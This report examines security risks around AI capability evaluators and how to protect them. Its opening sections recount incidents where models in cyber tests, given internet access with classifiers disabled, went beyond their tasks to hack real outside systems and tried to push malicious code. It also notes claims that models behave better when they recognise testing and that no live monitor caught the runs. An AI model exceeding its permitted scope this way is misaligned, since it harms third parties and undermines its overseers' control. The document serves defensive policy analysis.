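AISI disclosed on 4 August 2026 that AI models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. No intruder was involved. The models were supposed to break into simulated networks, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes two choices that made the accident possible. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and behaviour. Both choices were common in tests of a model's maximum capabilities.

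AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions that went beyond the task, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

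Models went out of bounds in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 must have accounted for nine of the ten, which is 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. These percentages do not predict how the models would behave elsewhere. AISI described most of the actions as connected, so the nine runs were not independent failures. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

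It is still unclear how much of the blame belongs to the test and how much to the models. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, though OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions did name the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. In some runs, the models broke out of the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not be sure when they understood that their targets were real. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined how failures of alignment, meaning failures to act as intended and respect limits, had contributed.

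### What the accident reveals about an evaluator's access

The incident is a rare public example of the access a government tester can have to a developer's models. As a trusted partner, AISI could use versions that no customer could buy, turn off their filters and connect them to the internet. Somebody who took over a tester's account might have been able to do the same. The intruder would then have been using the AI from British government computers, and the victims of any attack might at first have blamed AISI.

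The test machines also sent traffic to outside targets for up to three days before anyone stopped them. This began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. An intruder who used the models less conspicuously could have gone undetected for longer.

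But the accident does not show that AISI would be easy to break into, because the models were already inside the test environment, with permission to use the internet, and did not have to get past the institute's defences. That environment was separate from AISI's other systems, and AISI reported that no model had tried to break out of it. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm.

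AISI took longer to tell the developers. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. The EMA took eight days to tell BioNTech about the breach of the EMA's systems. AISI's delay mattered less because the incident was an accident and AISI had already stopped the test, but an intruder could have spent those six days using what they had learned about the developer.

The accident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, and the institute could resume most of its activity only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A hostile intrusion could presumably force a similar pause. If developers or governments were waiting for the results, the attacker would delay a decision about a model without stealing or publishing anything, just as ransomware at a trial-software company held up researchers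 during the pandemic.

### One testing company, several developers

Irregular, one of the private evaluators, had a different accident in the same month. It told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment meant that they did. The made-up name of a target in one exercise happened to match a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July and had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

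OpenAI wrote that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) identified those developers as Anthropic and Meta.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cyber evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

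These accidents support the argument that a shared evaluator concentrates risk, because a single faulty environment caused problems for three rival developers at once. An intruder who controlled such an environment might interfere with all of their tests or read the results. The accidents do not show that Irregular's own network was insecure, since the fault let models out and no intruder is known to have used it to get in.

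A developer's models can also endanger its suppliers. Hugging Face runs a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in 2026, and the company attributed the breach to a systemic failure of both alignment and security, according to Otto (2026) in *OpenAI*.

A count of attacks on evaluators should leave these cases out, because the evaluators were the source of the activity, not its target. Some headlines make the cases sound like the work of hackers. Ofonagoro's refers to "breaches", and CyberScoop's is *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Those words are defensible, because the models did enter or try to enter other people's systems.

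### Could a state breach have gone unreported?

The lack of a confirmed state breach is weak evidence that none has happened, because espionage is easy to miss and governments can take years to accuse anyone publicly. Western governments described the 2016 attack on the World Anti-Doping Agency in detail two years later, and France waited eight years to blame Russia's military intelligence service for the attack on Macron's campaign. AISI has only been testing models since 2023. If a state broke into an evaluator in 2025, the public might not learn of it until the 2030s.

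AISI published an embarrassing account of its accident a week after the alert, which is some reason to think that it would also report a break-in. However, its models had contacted outsiders, who could have gone public themselves. A theft of AISI's own files would have no such witnesses, and the government might keep it secret so that the thieves wouldn't learn what investigators knew.

States may also have had less need to break into AI suppliers. Lapsus$ published samples of what it said was Mercor's data, and ShinyHunters put the European Commission's files online for anyone to download. An intelligence service could collect this material, or buy more from the gangs, without attacking a supplier.

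## Could an altered leak discredit an AI safety evaluation?

An altered leak could probably discredit an AI safety evaluation, at least for a while, because evaluators' files contain provisional results that outsiders cannot check. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented such a leak, so this is an inference from leaks in medicine, sport and politics.

### An invented example

Suppose a government testing body gives an unreleased model 200 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. The testers and the developer have agreed that any model completing more than 50% of the tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. A second AI model grades the attempts, and the draft report records 110 successes, or 55%.

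An employee then checks the marking by hand. In 70 of the 110 cases, the model described an attack but never carried it out. That leaves 40 real successes, or 20%, and the final report puts the model well below the limit.

Meanwhile, hackers have copied the testing body's files. They publish an unaltered picture of the draft's results page under their own title, "Secret report: AI failed safety test", and leave out the messages about the marking error.

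The testing body cannot call the page a forgery, because its own staff wrote it. It can explain that the figure was wrong, but it must then admit that a failing result became a passing one shortly before release. Suspicious readers will wonder whether the developer asked for the change. To prove that the correction was right, the testers would have to show the 70 attempts, which might help an attacker. A digital signature or a hash published in advance could help prove that the correction came before the leak, but not that the new marking was fair.

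The EMA email about broken mRNA was similarly misleading without the later email about better batches. But in that case the vaccine itself had improved, whereas here only the marking has changed, not the model, which is harder to explain to the public.

The draft was weak evidence of a failure even before the correction. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the dangerous tasks someone might set, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The true figure could have been above or below the limit, anywhere from 48% to 62%. The leaked page would not show this unless the draft stated it.

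### A leak that hides a failure

The same trick can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the first draft records only 40 successes because a time limit cut the model off in the middle of 70 other tasks. The testers allow more time, the model completes all 70, and the correct figure is 110 out of 200, or 55%. The hackers publish only the first draft, under the title "Independent testers clear new AI".

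If a leak is altered to show that a model passed, the testers will seem to have changed their minds when the final report appears, and anyone who wants the model released can quote the leaked result. A passed test is less newsworthy than a failed one, so this leak would probably get less attention. It could still do harm if it reached the few officials or customers deciding whether to use the model.

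### Who would gain?

A rival developer could gain from a leak altered to show a failed evaluation, and so could a government that wanted its own country's AI companies to catch up. Someone who had bet against the tested developer's shares might profit within hours. Opponents of outside testing could cite the leak as proof that evaluators cover up for the companies they test.

The developer and its investors would most obviously gain if the failure stayed hidden. Criminals or spies who hoped to misuse the model would also benefit if it were released without stronger safeguards. But a motive would not be enough to identify the leaker, because a hostile state could publish the flattering draft so that people would blame the developer when the real result emerged.

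States have already been suspected of trying to damage an AI company's reputation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of probably fake accounts on X that claimed, from late 2025, that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI called the claim entirely false. It linked these accounts to a second set, which posted material that people probably based in China had made with ChatGPT. The first set amplified the second, and both quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, and it was judging an attack on itself.

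The company compared the campaign with one that began in 2022 against rare-earth companies, including Australia's Lynas, that planned new plants in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant judged that the earlier campaign was meant to harm companies challenging China's dominance of the market. A state with similar aims in AI could use an evaluator's draft. The false claims about ChatGPT reached almost nobody, but they were made without evidence, and a genuine page from a testing body would have been more persuasive.

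### Why the results are easy to distort

A model's score depends partly on how testers run the test. When OpenAI announced its o3 and o3-mini models, it gave each one two very different scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Someone from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, said in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that one score was 10% or less and the other 25% or more. The commenter did not know why the scores differed but suggested extra computing power, access to tools or taking the majority answer from several attempts. If a test of dangerous abilities varied this much and the limit were 20%, a leaker could make the same model pass or fail by choosing which genuine score to publish.

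Government testers see such differences too. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the instructions given to the model, the software that connects the model to its tools, and how much text the model may produce.

Not every test is so sensitive. Epoch AI reran GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, on several leading models and found no significant difference from the developers' published scores. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so the conditions probably matter less than in long tasks where a model has to use tools.

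A leaker could also invent the limit. The EMA had a limit for intact mRNA, although it kept the figure secret. Evaluators have few agreed limits for AI, so a title such as "Model exceeds safety limit" could refer to a standard that nobody had adopted. In the United States, outsiders would struggle to check such a claim. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in September that officials released 132 pages that revealed little, after the group Protect Democracy sued for the government's framework for testing new models.

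Large corrections like the one in the invented example do happen. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) introduced an update that addressed errors in 42% of them. Anyone who now circulated old FrontierMath scores as a leak would be using authentic figures from a faulty test. Epoch AI faced little risk from this because it disclosed the problem before it had corrected scores. A government body that keeps its tests secret would find it harder to be so open.

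### Who could check a leaked result?

Several regulators held data on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, so reporters could ask Canada's health department whether the mRNA problem had been solved. But an AI evaluator may be the only organisation that knows its test questions and how it marked the answers.

Outsiders can test a released AI model more easily than they could measure the mRNA in a vaccine. If a leaked page showed a false score on a public test, other researchers could repeat the test within days. They could not repeat secret tests of dangerous abilities, or tests of a helpful-only model that is never released to the public.

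Readers can also compare a leak with what the developer and the evaluator have published. Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the technical reports they issue with new models. Researchers have begun to examine how far outsiders can verify these cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with Anthropic's earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google.

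Two published accounts can also give a leaker material. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. A leaker could publish one side's emails about this ordinary scientific disagreement under a title that accused the other side of lying.

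A leaker could also exploit financial ties between evaluators and developers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the test's questions and owns them. It can see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI holds back. A leaker could place the contract next to a high score for an OpenAI model, without altering either document, to imply that the company had bought the result. The accusation would be less convincing because Epoch AI itself disclosed the arrangement.

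### Cheaper fakes

AI has made it much easier to forge a technical document. In early 2026 an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be an engineer at a food delivery company wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered the most desperate ones worse pay. The post received 86,000 upvotes. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, its reporter asked for proof and received a photo of an employee badge and an 18-page paper marked "Confidential", full of charts and formulas.

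The paper fooled the reporter at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company pointed out the mistakes, and Google's Gemini identified the badge as mostly or entirely made by Google's AI. The reporter noted that such a paper would once have seemed credible because it took so long to write, but AI can now produce one within minutes. Non-specialists would have similar trouble recognizing a forged AI evaluation. Many of the people who could spot its errors work for evaluators or developers, so the public might not trust them to be impartial.

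Russian operators have already used AI to forge leaks on other subjects. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had banned accounts behind a covert campaign in Latin America. The operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). At least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

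The denials show that officials noticed the claims, but they don't show that many people believed them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often for forgery. In those reports, they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

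The best-documented effect came from an impersonation. The operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the story. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in the second-highest of six categories of reach, the first operation it had placed at that level.

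Most fakes are less successful. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some operations mass-produce poor AI content that attracts very little engagement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, listed at least three of the council's experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* concluded that this campaign had reached relatively small audiences. A fake AI safety institute could likewise list real researchers to make a forged evaluation look credible.

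A false story may also reach people through chatbots. A BBC journalist wrote a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated them as true, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

AI helps less with an altered leak than with a complete forgery, because the leaker still has to steal the original. The EMA leakers needed little more than screenshots and new titles, which were easy to make without AI. AI could help with heavier editing, though. A language model would probably have corrected the grammatical mistake in the altered Open Society Foundations files.

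Easy forgery also helps a developer that wants to hide a failure. If anyone can produce a convincing report in minutes, the developer can dismiss a genuine leaked report of that failure as AI-generated.

### The nearest real cases

The closest known case involved exaggerated claims about a model's ability, not its safety. A screenshot on X claimed to show leaked test scores for DeepSeek V4, including 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have beaten the leading American models of the time. AI Insight Log's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* reports that readers doubted it partly because it gave an "impossible" 99.4% on AIME, a mathematics contest. That argument is weak because, although a single attempt at the year's 30 questions cannot produce 99.4%, six attempts with one wrong answer in total would average that score. Better evidence came from Epoch AI's director,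 Jaime Sevilla, who denied that the model had been tested on FrontierMath, for which the screenshot also listed scores.

Secrets about unreleased models do leak. In March 2026, an accidental leak revealed that Anthropic was developing a model more capable than any it had released. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The leaked information was true, and there is no sign that anyone altered it.

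The lack of a documented case is better evidence here than it is for espionage, which is meant to stay hidden. A leak has to become public to discredit anyone, so a successful one would be hard to miss.

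## How can evaluators and suppliers be protected without weakening the tests?

Developers can let outsiders test a model thoroughly without giving them a copy that could be stolen, mainly by having them work inside a secured environment. Stronger login security and short-lived accounts would reduce the risk further. But these measures cost money that small evaluators may not have, and they do less to protect the emails and draft results that a leaker would want.

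### What the EU's auditors found

The EMA is one of dozens of EU bodies that each arrange their own computer security. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022), these bodies as a group were not prepared for the threats they faced. The auditors surveyed 65 of them and examined seven closely. Significant incidents, which can take months to investigate, rose from one in 2018 to 13 in 2020 and 17 in 2021.

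Only 35 of the 65 bodies had an IT officer whom colleagues could reach outside working hours. Attacks can come to light at any hour, as at the EMA, where the alarm went off in the middle of the night. More than a fifth of the bodies had no encrypted email service, and only 29% required security training for managers of systems with sensitive information. About a third had no IT security audit between the start of 2015 and early 2021.

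Some bodies also reported attacks late. One did not tell CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, that a very sophisticated attacker had attacked it, so the team lacked information it could have used to help others. The attack affected at least six bodies.

These figures do not show what went wrong at the EMA. The EMA took part in the survey but was not among the seven bodies that the auditors examined closely. Its own auditors did review its security in 2020. The European Court of Auditors cited the breach only as an example of a recent attack, in which data was manipulated "in a way designed to undermine trust in vaccines". The Court's only source was the EMA's notice, so its description is not independent evidence of the leakers' purpose.

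### The EU's new security rules

The European Commission announced common security rules for EU bodies in July 2020, months before the EMA breach. The resulting law took effect on 7 January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023).

The text published by the Council of the EU makes each body's top management responsible for security. Each body must assess its whole unclassified IT environment at least every two years, spend an adequate share of its IT budget on security and use two-step verification "as a norm". It must also take account of its suppliers' weaknesses and strengthen its purchasing rules, including by requiring suppliers to report incidents.

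A body that discovers a significant incident must warn CERT-EU and its host country's authorities within 24 hours. It must send CERT-EU an initial assessment within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. These deadlines might not have helped BioNTech, which waited eight days to hear about the EMA breach. Bodies must tell affected users of their systems "without undue delay" how to protect themselves, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours for this and does not clearly cover a company whose documents were stolen.

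The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board supervises the regulation, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) states that all EU bodies met that year's deadlines to set up a security framework by April, assess their security by July and take protective measures by September. The claim about September is the least certain, because bodies did not have to report specifically on those measures. The board counted eight significant incidents by early November, fewer than in 2024. It also cited an estimate that the EU institutions needed about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027, an increase it thought would be difficult to achieve quickly.

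Each EU body's security plan was due by 8 January 2026. In March, criminals broke into the Commission's cloud account through an altered security tool, even though the regulation already required EU bodies to secure their software supply chains. The Commission has to review the regulation by 8 January 2027.

The regulation covers the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but not AISI, CAISI or private evaluators. A private evaluator's security obligations to a developer depend largely on their contract.

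### Logins and accounts

Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for all their risk categories except model manipulation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes further safeguards that other industries use. These are expert recommendations, and nobody has measured how far they would reduce breaches at AI evaluators. But several would have blocked a step in the attacks on the EMA or the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA).

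Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys to protect logins from phishing. Typed codes do not fully protect an account, because a fake login page can ask for both the code and the password and pass them to the real site. A hardware key is a small device whose response works only for the genuine website's address, so a fake page cannot use it to log in. The key would not stop a malicious attachment like the one that suspected Chinese hackers sent to OpenAI's employees.

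A security key is useful only if the right person registers it. The EMA's intruders reportedly registered their own device with a token from an intercepted email. Hurel and colleagues do not discuss registration, but an evaluator could keep it out of email by handing over keys in person or checking a new employee's identity on a video call. The evaluator should be equally strict about replacing lost keys, since an attacker can pose as an employee who has lost one.

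Each account should give its user access only to what they need, a principle called least privilege. Charnock and colleagues also recommend separating duties so that, for example, one person creates an account and another approves it. At WADA, the hackers took over a single administrator's account and used it to create new ones, which a second approver might have noticed.

Both papers recommend accounts that expire automatically. The International Olympic Committee created an account for an observer at the Rio Olympics, and hackers logged in to it four days after the Games ended on 21 August 2016. That login would have failed if the account had expired with the closing ceremony.

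But expiry dates can hinder research. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need continued access to the same version of a model, even after an update replaces it, to repeat their results. A developer can allow for this by renewing access for a named person and purpose instead of leaving every account open.

### Where the tests run and who sees the data

Evaluators can't lose a model's weights if they never hold a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which the weights stay with the developer and evaluators use tools to study the model's internals through a controlled connection. For the most sensitive documents, the developer can provide a reading room on its premises and escort visitors.

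If the tests run on the developer's computers, however, the developer may see the questions and train the model to answer them. A secure enclave could help. This is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. In principle, the developer could load the model and the evaluator could load the questions without either seeing what the other loaded. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

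Hurel and colleagues also recommend "no-export" environments, which prevent users from taking the model out. Evaluators still need to take their findings away, so somebody has to check what they remove. If the developer does this, it could hold back an embarrassing result. An independent reviewer, or a rule that the developer may remove only specified kinds of secrets from the findings, would make that harder.

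Evaluators should keep different developers' data apart, with separate storage, passwords and encryption keys. The EMA break-in exposed documents from two rival vaccine developers. In the invented example, an evaluator that holds secrets from four developers is a better target than any one of them. If separation limited an intruder to one developer's data, that developer would again be the better target.

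Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Storing each company's information separately does not prevent this, because employees remember what they have learned. A large evaluator can assign different people to each client, but one with ten employees probably cannot.

Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to require evaluators to destroy data they no longer need. The criminals who attacked Hammersmith Medicines Research published volunteers' records that were up to 20 years old. An AI evaluator may need some old files to prove what a test showed. It could delete dangerous answers and working passwords while keeping the final report and the evidence for it in an offline archive.

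### Reporting a breach

Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require evaluators and developers to notify each other of breaches. They do not give a deadline, but the EU's 24-hour rule would be a reasonable model. After its models acted against outside targets in July 2026, AISI took six days to tell OpenAI. An early warning need not explain what happened, as long as it gives the developer enough information to cancel logins and treat messages from the evaluator with suspicion.

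A good report also requires good records. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that show who connected to a server and which files they opened. The EMA apparently lacked comprehensive audit trails.

Most of these controls protect the route from the evaluator to the model. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to the developer, but they also want the evaluator's own security assessed before it is given access. That assessment should cover email and shared documents, because an intruder who wants to publish a tester's worried message doesn't need to reach the model.

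### How deeper access improves a test

Shallow tests can miss dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who ask 500 times have only a 39% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A determined criminal who asks 5,000 times has a 99% chance of getting the answer. With grey-box access, testers could calculate the chance of that answer from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for it to appear.

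But Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that someone can also use those probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. The information that makes the test more precise would therefore also help a competitor or a spy.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the model's likely risk:

| Access | When it might be suitable | What the evaluator gains | What a breach could expose |
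|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with little information | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | A basic check for weaknesses | Dangerous answers and ways around safeguards |
| Grey-box, with substantial information | A model with much greater abilities | More precise measurements and the option of further training | Clues to the model's design and weaknesses in its filters |
| White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | Probably the most accurate assessment | Weights and training methods, unless technical barriers protect them |

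They believe these levels correspond to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They note that the standards may change over time.

The scheme is partly circular, because the developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before choosing the tests meant to measure that danger. If the developer wrongly calls a model a minor update, evaluators may get too little access to discover the mistake. Developers could reduce this problem by giving evaluators deeper access to a random sample of supposedly minor updates.

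Giving evaluators more time would also improve tests without revealing many more secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period would let evaluators repeat tests and fix errors, but it would also take more of the developer's staff time and might delay the release.

### When security becomes an excuse

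Hurel and colleagues report that security concerns have made developers cautious about admitting outsiders. Some of this caution is justified, but a developer that fears a bad result could cite the same concerns to keep them out. Outsiders cannot easily tell the difference, because the developer can say that explaining its concerns would be a security risk.

A developer that cites security when refusing a test is more believable if it offers a safer way to do the same test. A company may have a good reason not to send its weights to a small non-profit. But security is a less convincing explanation if the company also refuses to let the non-profit's staff examine the weights in a secured room.

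The security assessment that Hurel and colleagues propose could also become a way to exclude critics. A developer that sets its own requirements can make them too expensive for an evaluator it dislikes. An independent assessor working to a published standard would be fairer, and evaluators would have to pass only once.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risks of deeper access, partly because other industries already use similar safeguards. They cite guidance from several bodies, including the British medicines regulator and a US banking regulator. This is good evidence that the safeguards are practical, but weaker evidence that they would stop a state, since the EMA was hacked despite working in an industry with long experience of confidential submissions.

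### Who should pay?

Hurel and colleagues state who should carry out each control, but not who should pay for it. The developer could pay, since it benefits directly and usually has far more money than the evaluator. But an evaluator whose security budget comes from a single developer may hesitate to criticise it. If evaluators paid and raised their fees to cover the expense, academic groups and small non-profits that test for free would still struggle. Government funding would avoid both problems, but it could be cut and might make the evaluator dependent on the government.

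Small EU bodies faced a similar problem. The European Court of Auditors found that the smallest had no security experts. Under the regulation, several bodies can now share the tasks of a security officer or delegate some of them to CERT-EU. The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board reported that a joint contract also lets more than 70 bodies hire outside specialists.

Evaluators could likewise share a security team, paid for by all the large developers through a fund that none of them controls. The fund would need multi-year commitments. In 2020, CERT-EU got 94% of its budget of about €3.7 million from service agreements that its members renewed annually and could cancel at any time. The auditors warned that cancellations could force it to cut services, which would drive away more members. The regulation has since given CERT-EU its own line in the Commission's budget, along with contributions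 from bodies with separate funding. A shared team would be an attractive target because it would hold information about every evaluator's defences.

### Planning for a leak

Evaluators should also decide in advance what they will do if their documents are leaked online. The EU regulation requires every EU body to have a crisis plan for "major" incidents, and tasks CERT-EU with helping bodies communicate consistently and advising them on reporting crimes to the police. But an incident counts as major only if it overwhelms both the body and CERT-EU or significantly affects at least two EU bodies, so a damaging leak from one agency might not qualify.

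The evaluator should keep copies of important reports, test records and complete emails where an intruder on its main network cannot change them. It should also record who handles the copies, so that outsiders have less reason to suspect tampering. If a score changes between drafts, the archive should include the reason and the supporting evidence.

**A named spokesperson**, with a deputy for nights and weekends, should answer the press and have direct access to the staff who can compare the leak with the originals. The first statement should separate what the evaluator has confirmed from what it is still checking. "Page 12 is genuine, but the title is not ours" is more useful than a warning that some documents have been "manipulated". If an embarrassing document is real, the spokesperson should confirm it, because a vague denial will make later corrections less credible.

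The EMA cited the police investigation when it refused to show journalists what the leakers had changed. An evaluator cannot settle every detail with the police before a crime, but it can agree on a contact and on the kinds of information it may normally release. For instance, a list of altered pages may do less harm to an investigation than an account of how the intruders got in. If the police need more time, the evaluator's spokesperson can say so and give a date for the next statement. The evaluator's contracts with developers should also let it disclose limited confidential material to correct a false claim, after giving the developer a few hours to object.
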